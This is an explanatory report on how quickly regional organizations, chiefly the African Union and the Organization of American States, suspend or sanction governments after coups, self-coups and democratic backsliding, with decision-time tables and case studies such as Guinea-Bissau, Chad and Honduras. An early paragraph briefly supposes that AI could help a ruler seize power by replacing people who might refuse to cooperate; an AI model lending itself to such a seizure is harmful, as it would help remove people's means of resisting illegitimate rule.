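# How fast international organizations respond to coups and democratic breakdown

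## What is a response, and how is its speed measured?

Since the 1990s, regional organizations have adopted rules for dealing with members whose governments fall to a coup or dismantle their own democracy. These rules allow an organization to condemn the takeover, suspend the country or impose sanctions. Some organizations act within days, while others have argued over a single case for years. Delay can matter because a new ruler's hold on power often strengthens over time, as officials who hesitated at first start taking orders, opponents go to prison or abroad, and foreign governments get used to dealing with whoever is in charge.

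AI could shorten the time international organizations have to respond. A ruler who used AI to seize power would need fewer willing people for work such as watching opponents or running ministries, and so would face less risk of people refusing to cooperate.

### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the chief executive. In 1973, for example, the Chilean army under General Augusto Pinochet ousted the government of Salvador Allende. This definition follows Powell and Thyne (2011), whose *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* compared fourteen earlier studies. "Illegal" excludes lawful pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister to step down in 2008. "Overt" excludes plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent as an excuse for repression. The plotters must come from inside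 the state, so popular revolutions and foreign invasions do not count. A coup does not have to involve deaths, and most are bloodless.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the 1991 Soviet coup failed because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. An organization that suspends a country within the first week therefore acts before the coup counts as successful.

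In a self-coup, a sitting leader shuts down or overrides the legislature or the courts. President Kais Saied of Tunisia did this in July 2021, when he froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times (2024), recorded 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, about a third of them in the most recent decade. More than four in five such attempts succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

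Democratic backsliding is slower than a coup because an elected government removes the checks on its power one at a time, often by legal steps, as Viktor Orbán's government did in Hungary after 2010. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *Backsliding*, describe the usual order: a leader wins office and a legislative majority, uses them to take over the courts and the civil service, and then targets the press, the opposition and the voting laws. The process can stop at a weakened democracy or continue to outright authoritarian rule. The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Gothenburg that rates the world's governments, found that nearly a quarter of all countries were backsliding in 2025.

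Timing a response requires a starting point, and the three kinds of seizure differ greatly in how easy it is to identify one. A successful coup is easy to date because the officeholder changes within a day. In 1970 the political scientist Claude Welch called the coup "a sharp, clear event, easy to date." Powell and Thyne thought this too optimistic about coups that do not succeed. When they checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists, they rejected more than 800, including 167 in which nobody had made an open move against the leader and 139 that they could not match to a particular event. This matters less for organizations than for historians, because a failed coup leaves the old government in place and calls for no suspension.

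Self-coups usually have a date too, sometimes down to the hour. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, the National Assembly voted to end it just after 1:00 am, and Yoon gave way at about 4:30. The episode lasted about six hours, which is less time than most councils of ambassadors need to meet. It is harder to settle whether a self-coup has happened at all, because the leader is still the lawful president and will normally cite some emergency power. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, notes that self-coups overlap with slower, half-legal takeovers by incumbents, and that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have occurred. Chin and Wright, for example, leave out Evo Morales's escape from Bolivia's presidential term limits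 in 2017, because the courts approved it.

Legal rules add to the doubt. Sharan Grewal (2024) points out in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that some Western donors and regional organizations have rules that suspend aid after a military coup, but most have none for a self-coup. An official who recognizes the events in Tunis as a self-coup may therefore still have no rule to invoke.

Backsliding has no single starting day. Each step is small, legally arguable and often popular, and each makes the next one easier. Haggard and Kaufman argue that this disorients the public, which often cannot see what is happening until it is too late to respond. Researchers can usually use yearly ratings to identify the year backsliding began, but only afterwards. The measured speed of a response therefore depends on the starting date chosen. The European Parliament took eight years to open a case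 against Hungary if the count starts in 2010, when Orbán returned to office, but there was no delay at that stage if it starts with the Parliament's vote in 2018. Any figure for the speed of a response to backsliding should be given with its starting event.

### Three organizations and what they can withhold

The African Union has 55 member states, covering the whole continent. Its 15-member Peace and Security Council decides on suspensions. The Union must sanction any "unconstitutional change of government", a legal term that covers coups and a leader's refusal to leave office after losing an election. It can suspend the country from its seat, often within days, and call for travel bans and asset freezes against the people responsible. It has little money of its own to withhold. Smaller regional blocs can apply stronger economic pressure. Members of the West African bloc ECOWAS, for example,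 can close borders and block payments.

The Organization of American States has members from Canada to Chile. Their ambassadors meet in its Permanent Council in Washington, but suspending a member requires a two-thirds vote of the members in a special session of the General Assembly. The Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001 (the Democratic Charter) sets these rules, and the organization has suspended one member under it, Honduras in 2009. The main thing the organization can take away is a member's seat. The region's development bank, which makes the large loans, is a separate institution with its own board.

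The European Union has 27 members and can withhold far more from them. If a state breaches the Union's values, Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the other members to suspend some of that state's rights, including its vote in the Council, where ministers adopt laws, but not to expel it. The heads of government, excluding the accused state's, must first agree unanimously that the breach is serious and persistent. The Union also pays large sums to its poorer members, and a separate regulation, in force since 2021, lets ministers withhold some of that money by a weighted majority vote.

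Unlike decisions about seats and money, recognition of a government is a matter for other governments, not international organizations. An organization comes close to refusing recognition when it turns away a junta's delegation, and governments are often guided by that decision.

### The ladder of responses

The measures open to an organization run roughly from cheap to costly.

| Response | What it does | What it needs before it can bite |
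|---|---|---|
| Statement | Condemns the takeover and demands a return to constitutional rule | An agreed text |
| Mediation | Sends an envoy to negotiate an election date or a leader's release | Rulers willing to talk |
| Suspension | Bars the government from meetings and decisions without ending the country's membership | A formal decision |
| Targeted sanctions | Stop named people from travelling or using their money abroad | A list of names, and enforcement by banks and border officers |
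| Economic sanctions | Cut a whole country's trade, aid or access to finance | Neighbours and lenders willing to bear losses |
| Force | Threatens or sends troops to remove the new rulers | Soldiers, transport and money from member states |

Organizations can take several steps on the ladder at once or in quick succession. They often mediate and suspend a member at the same time, and they can threaten force before any sanctions have had time to work. In January 2017 ECOWAS troops entered Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh refused to accept an election defeat, and he left the country within days.

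The first two steps are not binding. A secretary-general can issue a condemnation the same evening, and counting that as the response would make almost every organization look fast. Suspension is usually the first binding measure, so it is the natural endpoint for measuring how long a decision takes. Suspension alone is a mild measure. Coup leaders may not much mind losing their country's seat at the African Union, and the main cost comes from donors and lenders who treat the suspension as a signal to stop paying.

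### Timing the stages

The best available model for timing a response comes from outside the study of coups, in Yf Reykers's *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (*Journal of European Public Policy*, online 2024, print 2025). Reykers divides a response into three stages: recognising that there is a crisis, deciding on measures, and implementing them. The model times each stage separately and also accounts for how precise and how binding each step is, so that a vague appeal on the first day does not rank above a binding order on the tenth. Reykers tried it on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Applying it to coups is a fairly natural extension, but we can't tell from the Ebola case how well it works there.

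The Ebola outbreak, which had killed over 11,000 people by February 2016, shows why the time an organization takes to formally recognize a crisis should be measured separately. According to *Ebola* (Busby, Grépin and Youde 2016), the World Health Organization officially learned of Guinea's cases in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until early August, more than four months later.

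Older measures of speed tend to miss this stage. In *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, Hardt (2013) timed 70 peace operations that four regional organizations set up between 1991 and 2009. The averages ranged from just under four months at the African Union to just over six at the European Union. Hardt measured from when the UN Security Council or the host country asked for an operation to when it began on the ground. This suits Hardt's question and gives exact dates, but it leaves out any months before the request and combines the time spent deciding with the time spent finding and moving people.

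Recognizing that a coup has happened takes hours, and the delay comes at later stages. African Arguments' *From Non‑Intervention to Non‑Indifference* credits the African Union's reformed institutions with a shorter path from warning to decision, but finds that results still depend on finance, logistics and political will. Recognizing a self-coup can take weeks of legal argument, and recognizing backsliding can take years.

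Reykers's three stages end when the organization has done what it decided to do. A seizure of power requires a fourth interval, because a travel ban can be fully in force without changing who governs or how. This interval lasts until the measure produces such a change, which may never happen.

Public records seldom show all four intervals separately, but two longer spans are easier to find. Decision time, which includes recognition, runs from the seizure of power, or another stated starting event, to the organization's first binding measure. Effect time, which includes implementation, runs from that measure to a change in who governs or how they govern.

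A change that follows a measure may not be its result, and sometimes no measure was taken. The European Parliament opened its Article 7 case against Hungary in 2018, but the other member states never suspended any of Hungary's rights under that article, though they did hold back money under other rules. Orbán has since left office, and the case is still open. In September 2026 tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* reported that the Parliament might close it in early 2027, and in December Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* reported resistance to that. The eight years between the opening of the case and the change of government are not an effect time, because Article 7 never produced a binding measure whose effect could be timed.

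### The reversal window

Entrenchment is the point at which those who seized power can no longer be removed by the pressure that could have removed them earlier. The time between the seizure and that point is the reversal window. Outside pressure arrives in time only if

recognition + decision + implementation + effect < reversal window.

Three invented cases, with all times in days, show how little the decision alone can settle.

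| Invented case | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Effect | Total | Window | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coup; quick suspension, donors slowly cut aid | 0 | 2 | 28 | 120 | 150 | 60 | No |
| B. Gradual capture of the courts; late but expensive sanctions | 200 | 120 | 30 | 150 | 500 | 700 | Yes |
| C. Coup; quick freeze of the state's foreign accounts | 0 | 2 | 3 | 45 | 50 | 60 | Yes |

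In case A the organization decides in two days, but its response comes three months too late. Even with an instant decision, the total would have been 148 days against a window of 60. In case B the members take nearly a year to recognise the problem and vote on it, but they succeed because the government needs almost two years to make itself safe. Only case C depends on a fast decision. If the members had argued for two weeks instead of two days, the total would have risen to 62 days and the same freeze would have come too late.

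The window for reversing a coup also depends on the kind of pressure. A junta that has adjusted to suspension from an organization may still fall if its neighbours stop buying its oil. The response can also change how long the window lasts. Sanctions may extend it if they leave the new ruler unable to pay the army, but may help to close it if they let the ruler blame foreigners for empty shops. Nobody can measure the window while it is still open, so an organization's members have to guess how long they have when they choose their measures.

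## How does the African Union suspend coup governments within days?

After a military coup, the African Union usually suspends the country within two or three days. It can act that fast because its member states already agreed which takeovers to punish and how, in four texts written between 2000 and 2007. In an ordinary coup, these rules leave the ambassadors who apply them little to debate. The member states also left the decision in each case to the Peace and Security Council, whose fifteen members all keep ambassadors in Addis Ababa. When the Council has been slow to suspend a country, or has not done so, the reasons have been political.

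### The four texts

The oldest text comes from a summit in Lomé, the capital of Togo, in July 2000. In the Organization of African Unity's *Declaration on the Framework for an OAU Response to Unconstitutional Changes* (2000), usually called the Lomé Declaration, the leaders of the African Union's predecessor named four situations as unconstitutional changes of government:

1. a military coup against a democratically elected government;
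2. an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government;
3. the replacement of such a government by rebels or other armed groups;
4. a government's refusal to hand over power to the winner of a free and fair election.

The Organization of African Unity's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, from the same summit, restricts the definition to those four situations. A self-coup, such as President Saied's in Tunisia, is not among them.

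The Lomé Declaration also set a timetable. The organization's chairman and secretary-general condemn the takeover at once, and its conflict committee meets urgently. The new rulers then get up to six months to restore constitutional order. During those months, the organization suspends their delegates from its main policy meetings as a holding measure, though the country still owes its dues. The secretary-general also asks the coup leaders what they intend. If they still refuse after six months, the members impose measures such as visa bans and trade restrictions. The scheme's weakness was that a declaration binds governments only politically.

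The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, strengthened the legal basis for suspension. Under Article 30, governments that come to power by unconstitutional means "shall not be allowed to participate in the activities of the Union." The ban covers all activities, not just policy meetings. It also isn't limited to coups against elected leaders, and the Union has suspended countries whose ousted ruler was undemocratic, including Sudan after the army removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019.

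But the Act did not name a body to decide whether a government had come to power unconstitutionally. Article 23 leaves heavier sanctions, such as cutting transport links, to the Assembly of heads of state. The Assembly has to meet only once a year, and two-thirds of the members must approve an extra session. Under the Act alone, the response to a coup might have had to wait for the next summit.

The African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, which the leaders adopted in 2002, created the missing body. Article 7(1)(g) lets the Council, acting with the head of the Union's Commission (its secretariat), "institute sanctions whenever an unconstitutional change of Government takes place", in line with the Lomé Declaration. In the same article, member states agree that the Council acts on their behalf and promise to carry out its decisions, so the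 full membership does not need to vote on them.

Much of the speed comes from the rules of procedure in Article 8. Every Council member must keep a representative at headquarters at all times, so nobody has to fly in. The head of the Commission or any member state can propose an agenda item, and no state may oppose its inclusion. Ten members make a quorum. A Council member that is a party to the situation presents its case and then leaves, so a coup government with a seat on the Council cannot vote on its own suspension.

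The members of the Peace and Security Council try to reach consensus first. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. If ten members vote, seven are enough to suspend a country. If all fifteen vote, suspension needs ten votes, so six members can block it.

The fourth text is the African Union's 2007 *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*. Article 23 widened the definition to include not only the Lomé situations but also changes to a constitution that undermine the democratic transfer of power, though the Union has rarely acted against presidents who extend their own terms. Article 24 lets the Council step in while a country's constitutional order is still only under threat.

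Article 25 turned the power to suspend into a duty. The Council must suspend a state when it observes an unconstitutional change "and that diplomatic initiatives have failed". The Council does not apply the second condition strictly. It cited Article 25(1) in both of its 2025 suspensions, one and two days after the coups, when diplomacy had hardly begun. But a strict reading would slow the Council down, since nobody can know on the first day that diplomacy has failed, so the condition gives members a legal reason to wait when they would prefer to.

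Under the same article, coup leaders may not stand in the election meant to restore democracy or hold political office afterwards, and a court of the Union may try them. The Union has not enforced the election ban consistently. Coup leaders in Gabon and Guinea ran anyway, and both countries then got their seats back, according to *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization. In February 2026 the other members elected Gabon to the Peace and Security Council. The Institute called this a "seeming violation" of the Protocol, under which Council members are supposed to respect constitutional government.

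A suspension has no fixed end. Under Article 26, the Council lifts it once "the situation that led to the suspension is resolved", and the Council decides when that has happened. The Council suspended Sudan in October 2021. It reaffirmed the suspension in February 2026, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), and in October Sudan's foreign minister was still pressing for the country's return, according to allAfrica's *Foreign Minister* (2026).

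### Guinea-Bissau, 26 to 28 November 2025

Guinea-Bissau, a small West African country, held elections in November 2025. On 26 November, shortly before the results were due, soldiers seized power and arrested President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, senior officers and election officials.

The Union's election observers, led by the former Mozambican president Filipe Nyusi, were already in the country and issued a joint statement that day with the observers from ECOWAS and a forum of West African elders. The chairperson of the Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, also condemned the coup that day in a published statement (African Union, 2025). He called for Embaló's release and cited the Constitutive Act, the Lomé Declaration and the Charter. The Union had completed recognition, the first of Reykers's stages, within a day.

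On Thursday 27 November, West African heads of state held an emergency summit by video as ECOWAS's Mediation and Security Council.

The Peace and Security Council met in emergency session on Friday 28 November. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2025) lists Youssouf, two ECOWAS representatives and Guinea-Bissau's own ambassador among the speakers. The Council immediately suspended Guinea-Bissau from all the Union's activities until it restored constitutional order, and backed the outcome of the ECOWAS summit. It told the soldiers to let the electoral commission finish its count and the winner take office, and threatened everyone involved in the coup with targeted sanctions if the interference continued.

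The African Union decided to suspend Guinea-Bissau two days after the military takeover. It released the communiqué a day later, on Saturday, according to The Independent's *AU suspends Guinea-Bissau after military takeover*.

The ambassadors did not have to write much of this from scratch, because they had suspended Madagascar six weeks earlier. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communique of the 1306th Meeting of the PSC* (2025), the paragraphs that condemn that coup and suspend the country are almost word for word those used for Guinea-Bissau, apart from the names and dates, and the threat of targeted sanctions is nearly identical. The Lomé timetable would have put such sanctions six months away, but in both communiqués the Council threatened them immediately and set no date.

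Soldiers seized power in Madagascar on 14 October, after weeks of street protests, and the Council suspended the country the next day. An emergency session on the crisis on 13 October had given the Council a head start. Article 24 of the Charter allows this kind of early involvement, though here it did not stop the coup.

The Guinea-Bissau case also shows that the Council can suspend a government without establishing who was behind the coup. The Institute for Security Studies noted an allegation that Embaló had engineered the coup against himself to keep the opposition from winning. The soldiers' seizure of power was enough for a suspension whether or not this was true. On the first day, the Union demanded Embaló's release, even though he was behind the coup if the allegation is true. The soldiers have since postponed elections until November 2028, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s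 military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026).

### Decision times since 2005

The African Union suspended Egypt two days after the 2013 coup. The army removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communique* (2013) on Egypt is dated 5 July, and China Daily's *AU suspends Egypt's membership* (2013) reported the suspension that day. Hardt and Sasley's *Dates of Suspension and Readmittance* (2018), which lists the Union's suspensions from 2005 to 2013, gives the date as 1 July, before the coup had happened. Suspension dates therefore need checking, even in scholarly work.

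These are the fifteen suspensions that can be dated to the day:

| Country | Takeover | Suspension | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritania | 3 August 2005 | 4 August 2005 | 1 |
| Mauritania | 6 August 2008 | 9 August 2008 | 3 |
| Guinea | 23 December 2008 | 29 December 2008 | 6 |
| Madagascar | 17 March 2009 | 17 March 2009 (doubtful) | 0 |
| Niger | 18 February 2010 | 19 February 2010 | 1 |
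| Mali | 22 March 2012 | 22 March 2012 (doubtful) | 0 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 12 April 2012 | 17 April 2012 | 5 |
| Central African Republic | 24 March 2013 | 25 March 2013 | 1 |
| Egypt | 3 July 2013 | 5 July 2013 | 2 |
| Mali | 24 May 2021 | 1 June 2021 | 8 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 January 2022 | 31 January 2022 | 7 |
| Niger | 26 July 2023 | 22 August 2023 (announced) | 27 |
| Gabon | 30 August 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 1 |
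| Madagascar | 14 October 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 1 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 26 November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 2 |

The median is two days, and thirteen of the fifteen suspensions came within a week.

Some of the dates are more reliable than others. The Council's own documents support those for Egypt, Burkina Faso and the two 2025 cases. The first eight suspension dates come from Hardt and Sasley, and the two that imply a delay of zero days look doubtful. They would mean that the Council met and decided on the day of the takeover, and they come from the same list that has the wrong date for Egypt. If both suspensions came three days after the coup, the median would be three days.

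Niger's figure depends on what counts as the decision. The African Union Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on Niger on 14 August 2023, 19 days after the coup, according to its *Communiqué* (2026) on Burkina Faso and Niger. PolGeoNow's *AU Suspensions at All-time High* reported that the Union announced the suspension on 22 August, 27 days after the coup. Niger is the slowest case in the table by either date.

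Several suspensions are missing because only the month is certain. The Institute for Security Studies' *The AU reneges on its stance against coups d’état* describes the suspensions of Togo in February 2005, Burkina Faso in September 2015 and Mali in August 2020 as immediate. That probably overstates the speed for Togo, since ECOWAS had already suspended the country. PolGeoNow dates the suspensions of Guinea and Sudan to September and October 2021, the months of their coups. Sudan's coup was on 25 October, so that suspension took at most six days. Sudan's earlier suspension, in 2019, took about eight weeks. Adding these six cases would leave the median at two or three days.

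Two more cases don't fit the table. Burkina Faso had a second coup in September 2022, but the country was already suspended. The Union also suspended Ivory Coast on 9 December 2010, after President Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept his election defeat, but that case has no single day of takeover to count from. *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists it as the only African Union suspension attributed to a leader clinging to power.

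No coup in Africa appears to have succeeded in 2026. On 29 August soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, for several hours in the capital but failed to take power (allAfrica, *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses*, 2026). Three days later Youssouf condemned any attempt to seize power by force (New Vision, *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger*, 2026), although the Union still barred Tiani's government from its meetings because he had himself taken power by force in 2023. In April 2026 six countries were under suspension for unconstitutional changes of government, according to the United Nations' development agency (UNDP, 2026). Two months earlier, Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation with Member States in Political Transition* (2026) had named six states in transition: Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar,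 Mali, Niger and Sudan.

The three longest gaps in the table are for Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, neighbours in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. All three armies were fighting jihadist insurgents when the coups happened. The Council may hesitate to suspend a government whose army other members depend on. But three cases are weak evidence, and the Council suspended Mali immediately in 2020, during the same war. The exceptions to the usual practice give a better idea of what makes the Council wait.

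### When the Council waited

In October 2014 crowds in Burkina Faso brought down President Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years and wanted to change the constitution to run again. The army took over. ECOWAS took no firm stand at first, but the Peace and Security Council gave the soldiers two weeks to hand power to a civilian government. They did so, and the Council did not suspend the country. Less than a year later the presidential guard overthrew the civilian interim president, Michel Kafando. The Council suspended Burkina Faso immediately and also imposed sanctions.

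The popular uprising probably helps explain the gentler treatment in 2014, but it can't be the whole explanation. Egypt's army also acted amid mass protests in 2013, and the African Union suspended Egypt within two days.

In Sudan, the army removed Bashir in April 2019 after months of protests, and the Council again gave the soldiers two weeks to hand power to civilians. When they did not, it extended the deadline by 60 days. After the killing of civilian protesters, the Council suspended Sudan about three weeks before the new deadline.

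There is a reasonable case for setting a deadline before suspending a country, because the Council can no longer use the threat of suspension to get the soldiers to leave once it has carried it out. In Burkina Faso, a deadline achieved the aim of suspension in two weeks. Setting a deadline first also fits Article 25 of the Charter, under which the Council is supposed to suspend a country only after diplomacy has failed.

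A deadline works only if the Council is willing to enforce it. The Council extended Sudan's deadline, so the soldiers missed the first date without penalty and stayed in power through the weeks that followed. One success and one failure are not enough to show which is typical, and Burkina Faso's soldiers may have been ready to leave anyway.

Critics cite Chad more than any other case. President Idriss Déby died on 20 April 2021, reportedly of wounds from a battle with rebels. Under Article 81 of Chad's constitution, the president of the National Assembly should have taken over and elections should have followed within 45 to 90 days. Instead, a military council led by Déby's son Mahamat dissolved the Assembly, suspended the constitution and gave itself 18 months in power, with the option of a further term.

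At its first meeting on Chad, the Peace and Security Council cited the applicable rules in the Constitutive Act, the Lomé Declaration and the Charter, but it only expressed "serious concern" and urged the army to restore constitutional order. It then sent a fact-finding mission. On 14 May, after what the Institute for Security Studies calls lengthy discussions, the Council decided against suspension and in effect accepted the 18-month plan, on condition that the soldiers did not extend the transition and that members of the military council did not run in the elections.

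The Council's reasons were mainly about security. It said in its statement that Chad was at the forefront of the fight against terrorism in the Sahel and around Lake Chad, and described the country as a natural barrier between Libya's disorder and the rest of the region. If Chad's army had split or come home, several neighbours would have been affected.

This worry had some basis, since the army said rebels had just killed the president, and the rebels were still fighting. The Council might therefore have feared that Chad's army would collapse, but the argument gives no reason why suspension would have caused that. A suspended country loses its seat at meetings, and no rule stops its neighbours from fighting alongside its soldiers.

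The Institute for Security Studies objected on different grounds, citing precedent. It said the Council had suspended every state where soldiers or armed groups had clearly seized power in the previous twenty years. The Council had given Burkina Faso and Sudan extra time, but with strict demands. Its members had discussed security in Sudan's case too, and had still told the army to hand over power at once. The Institute warned that leniency towards Chad would damage the rule everywhere else. PolGeoNow considered whether the Council might have cared less because Chad was not a democracy before the coup, but noted that this had never stopped the Council before. The Council had also suspended Egypt despite its military strength.

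Neither condition was met. When the 18 months ran out in 2022, Chad extended the transition by two years, and the Council still did not suspend the country. Mahamat Déby ran for president in 2024 and won.

It is much harder to tell whether Chad's treatment encouraged other soldiers. Mali's army removed the country's interim president ten days after the Council's decision on Chad, which could suggest a link, but Mali's officers had already taken power once, in August 2020, and had their own quarrels with the interim government. They also did not get the same leniency, since the Council suspended Mali eight days after the president's removal.

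The delay over Niger in 2023 had another cause, a possible war among member states. It was clear which rule applied, because soldiers had overthrown an elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. But ECOWAS was threatening to reinstate him by force, which the Council did not support, and neighbouring governments were still trying to persuade the soldiers to back down. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the Union and ECOWAS had also issued ultimatums that did not match. Niger's part in the fight against jihadists may have made some ambassadors more reluctant to suspend it. Gabon's army seized power on 30 August, eight days after the Union announced Niger's suspension, and the Council suspended Gabon the next day under the same rules.

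## How fast has the Organization of American States used its Democratic Charter?

The Organization of American States (OAS) has suspended only one member under its Democratic Charter, Honduras. It did so about a week after soldiers flew the country's president out in June 2009, which was quick, though slower than the African Union usually is. Elected governments in Venezuela and Nicaragua dismantled checks and balances over several years, and both gave notice to leave the OAS before the other members had agreed on a penalty.

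### Resolution 1080 and the gap it left

The members adopted the Charter's forerunner, Resolution 1080, in June 1991. It required the Secretary General to call a meeting of the Permanent Council immediately after a "sudden or irregular interruption" of democratic government, and the foreign ministers or the General Assembly to meet within ten days. The members used the resolution four times in the 1990s, for Haiti, Peru, Guatemala (after a failed self-coup in 1993) and Paraguay.

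Resolution 1080 set a deadline for meeting but named no penalty. In 1997, an amendment to the organization's founding treaty gave the Assembly the power to suspend a member whose elected government had been overthrown by force. That power did not fit a case like Peru's, where President Alberto Fujimori had closed Congress in 1992 with the army's help but had not been overthrown himself. He stayed in office until 2000.

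After Fujimori's fall, Peru's new government proposed a charter that would also cover elected leaders who erode democracy, according to Palestini's *Why is the collective protection of democracy in the Americas doomed to fail?* (2021). Some Latin American governments resisted, fearing interference in their affairs. The foreign ministers adopted the text in Lima on 11 September 2001. Thomas Legler recalls in Americas Quarterly's *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain* that they hurried the session so the US secretary of state could fly home after that morning's attacks.

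### Articles 17 to 21

The steps in the OAS's *Inter-American Democratic Charter* (2001) run from help that a government asks for to a penalty that it cannot veto.

| Article | Who can start it | Does the government have to agree? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A government that thinks its democracy or its own power is at risk | Yes, it makes the request | Assistance from the Secretary General or the Permanent Council |
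| 18 | The Secretary General or the Permanent Council | Yes, in advance | A visit, a report and a decision by the Council |
| 20 | Any member state or the Secretary General | No | Diplomacy, then a special session of the General Assembly |
| 21 | The special session | No | Suspension, by a two-thirds vote |

Under Article 20, a single member state can ask for an immediate meeting of the Permanent Council, which assesses the situation and may send mediators. If diplomacy fails or the case is too urgent to wait for it, the Council must immediately call a special session of the General Assembly. The Charter has no equivalent of Resolution 1080's ten-day limit.

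What OAS members can do depends on two terms that the Charter doesn't define. Diplomats usually read an "interruption" of the democratic order as a clean break, such as a coup. An "alteration" of the constitutional regime is closer to what elected governments do when they take over the courts or rewrite the election rules. Under Article 19, either one is an obstacle to a government's participation in OAS meetings while it lasts. A government that packs its courts can quite easily face a meeting under Article 20, which applies to alterations. But the Assembly can suspend that government under Article 21 only if it finds that democracy has been interrupted.

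The members have not distinguished between the terms in practice. In 2009 they called the Honduran coup an "alteration" in one paragraph of a resolution and an "interruption" in another. The Carter Center urged them to agree on what the terms meant rather than reopen the text for negotiation. Legler still counts the lack of a clear definition among the Charter's weaknesses.

Article 21 also requires that "diplomatic initiatives have failed" before a member is suspended, as does the African Union's later charter. Unlike the African Union's Peace and Security Council, the OAS applied this requirement literally, which delayed Honduras's suspension by three days.

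The last requirement for suspending a member is a yes vote from two-thirds of all member states, not only those voting, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. That means 23 of the 34 active members, or 24 if the count includes Cuba, which does not take part. Lifting a suspension also requires a two-thirds vote.

### Honduras, 2009 to 2011

President Manuel Zelaya wanted to poll Hondurans on whether the November 2009 elections should include a vote on calling an assembly to rewrite the constitution. His opponents suspected him of seeking a second term, which the constitution forbade. The courts ordered him to stop, but he continued with the plan. On 26 June, two days before the poll was due, the Permanent Council passed a resolution on Honduras and agreed to send a commission there, but the coup took place before the commission arrived.

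Early on Sunday 28 June, soldiers with an arrest warrant from a civilian court stormed the presidential palace and detained Zelaya. They put him on a plane to Costa Rica, although the warrant did not allow them to deport him. That afternoon Congress accepted a letter of resignation, which Zelaya denied writing, and replaced him with its own president, Roberto Micheletti. The Permanent Council met the same day, condemned the coup and called a special session of the General Assembly.

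On 1 July the Assembly adopted the OAS's *Resolution on the Political Crisis in Honduras* (2009), which demanded Zelaya's unconditional return to office and refused to recognize any government resulting from the coup. The Assembly gave the Secretary General, José Miguel Insulza, 72 hours to restore Zelaya through diplomacy. If he failed, it would suspend Honduras "forthwith". Insulza flew to the capital, Tegucigalpa, on 3 July but made no progress. Micheletti's government then announced that it was leaving the OAS, but the OAS disregarded the notice because it did not recognize that government.

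All 33 other active members voted to suspend Honduras, with immediate effect. The OAS's *Suspension of the Right of Honduras to Participate* (2009) gives the date as 4 July, and the Mail & Guardian's *OAS suspends Honduras over coup against Zelaya* (2009) puts the vote late that night. According to *Recent OAS Documents on Cuba and Honduras* (2009), the session began on the 4th but members adopted the text early on the 5th. The decision therefore took six or seven days.

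The resolution only encouraged members to review their relations with Honduras. The Mail & Guardian reported that Venezuela, Brazil and others had wanted mandatory wording. The United States and Europe suspended aid. Honduras still had to meet its human rights obligations while suspended from the OAS, as the region's human rights commission, the IACHR (2009), pointed out. A delegation from the commission visited in August and confirmed a pattern of arbitrary detentions and excessive force.

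None of this put Zelaya back in office. He secretly returned to Honduras on 21 September and took refuge in the Brazilian embassy. On 30 October the two sides signed the Tegucigalpa/San José accord, which provided for a unity government and left Zelaya's reinstatement to a vote in Congress, but set no date for it. Porfirio Lobo won the regular election on 29 November. Three days later, Congress voted overwhelmingly against reinstating Zelaya. Legler describes a widespread sense of betrayal in the region, because the United States had allegedly broken a promise not to recognize the winner unless Zelaya was reinstated first.

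In May 2011 Lobo and Zelaya signed a further agreement that let Zelaya return home safely. On 1 June the General Assembly readmitted Honduras by 32 votes to 1, with Ecuador voting against, after almost 23 months of suspension. Newmeyer concludes in *The Honduran Coup of 2009* that the OAS took the most severe steps its Charter allowed but did not reverse the coup.

Micheletti's government had to hold out for only seven months, because Zelaya's term was due to end in January 2010 anyway. Honduras had also scheduled the November election before the coup, so foreign governments could deal with a new president without accepting Micheletti. Suspending Honduras on the first day would have added a week of pressure, which seems unlikely to have changed the outcome.

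### Was Zelaya's removal constitutional?

Micheletti's supporters denied that there had been a coup. *Honduras* (Cassel 2009), the fullest legal treatment from the time, sets out their case before rejecting it. They pointed out that all 15 Supreme Court judges, the chief prosecutor and an overwhelming majority in Congress defended Zelaya's removal. They also argued that Zelaya had defied a court order, that Micheletti was next in the constitutional line of succession, and that civilians stayed in charge while the courts and Congress worked as before. Some defenders later also cited Article 239 of the constitution, under which any official who proposes to let presidents run again "immediately" loses office.

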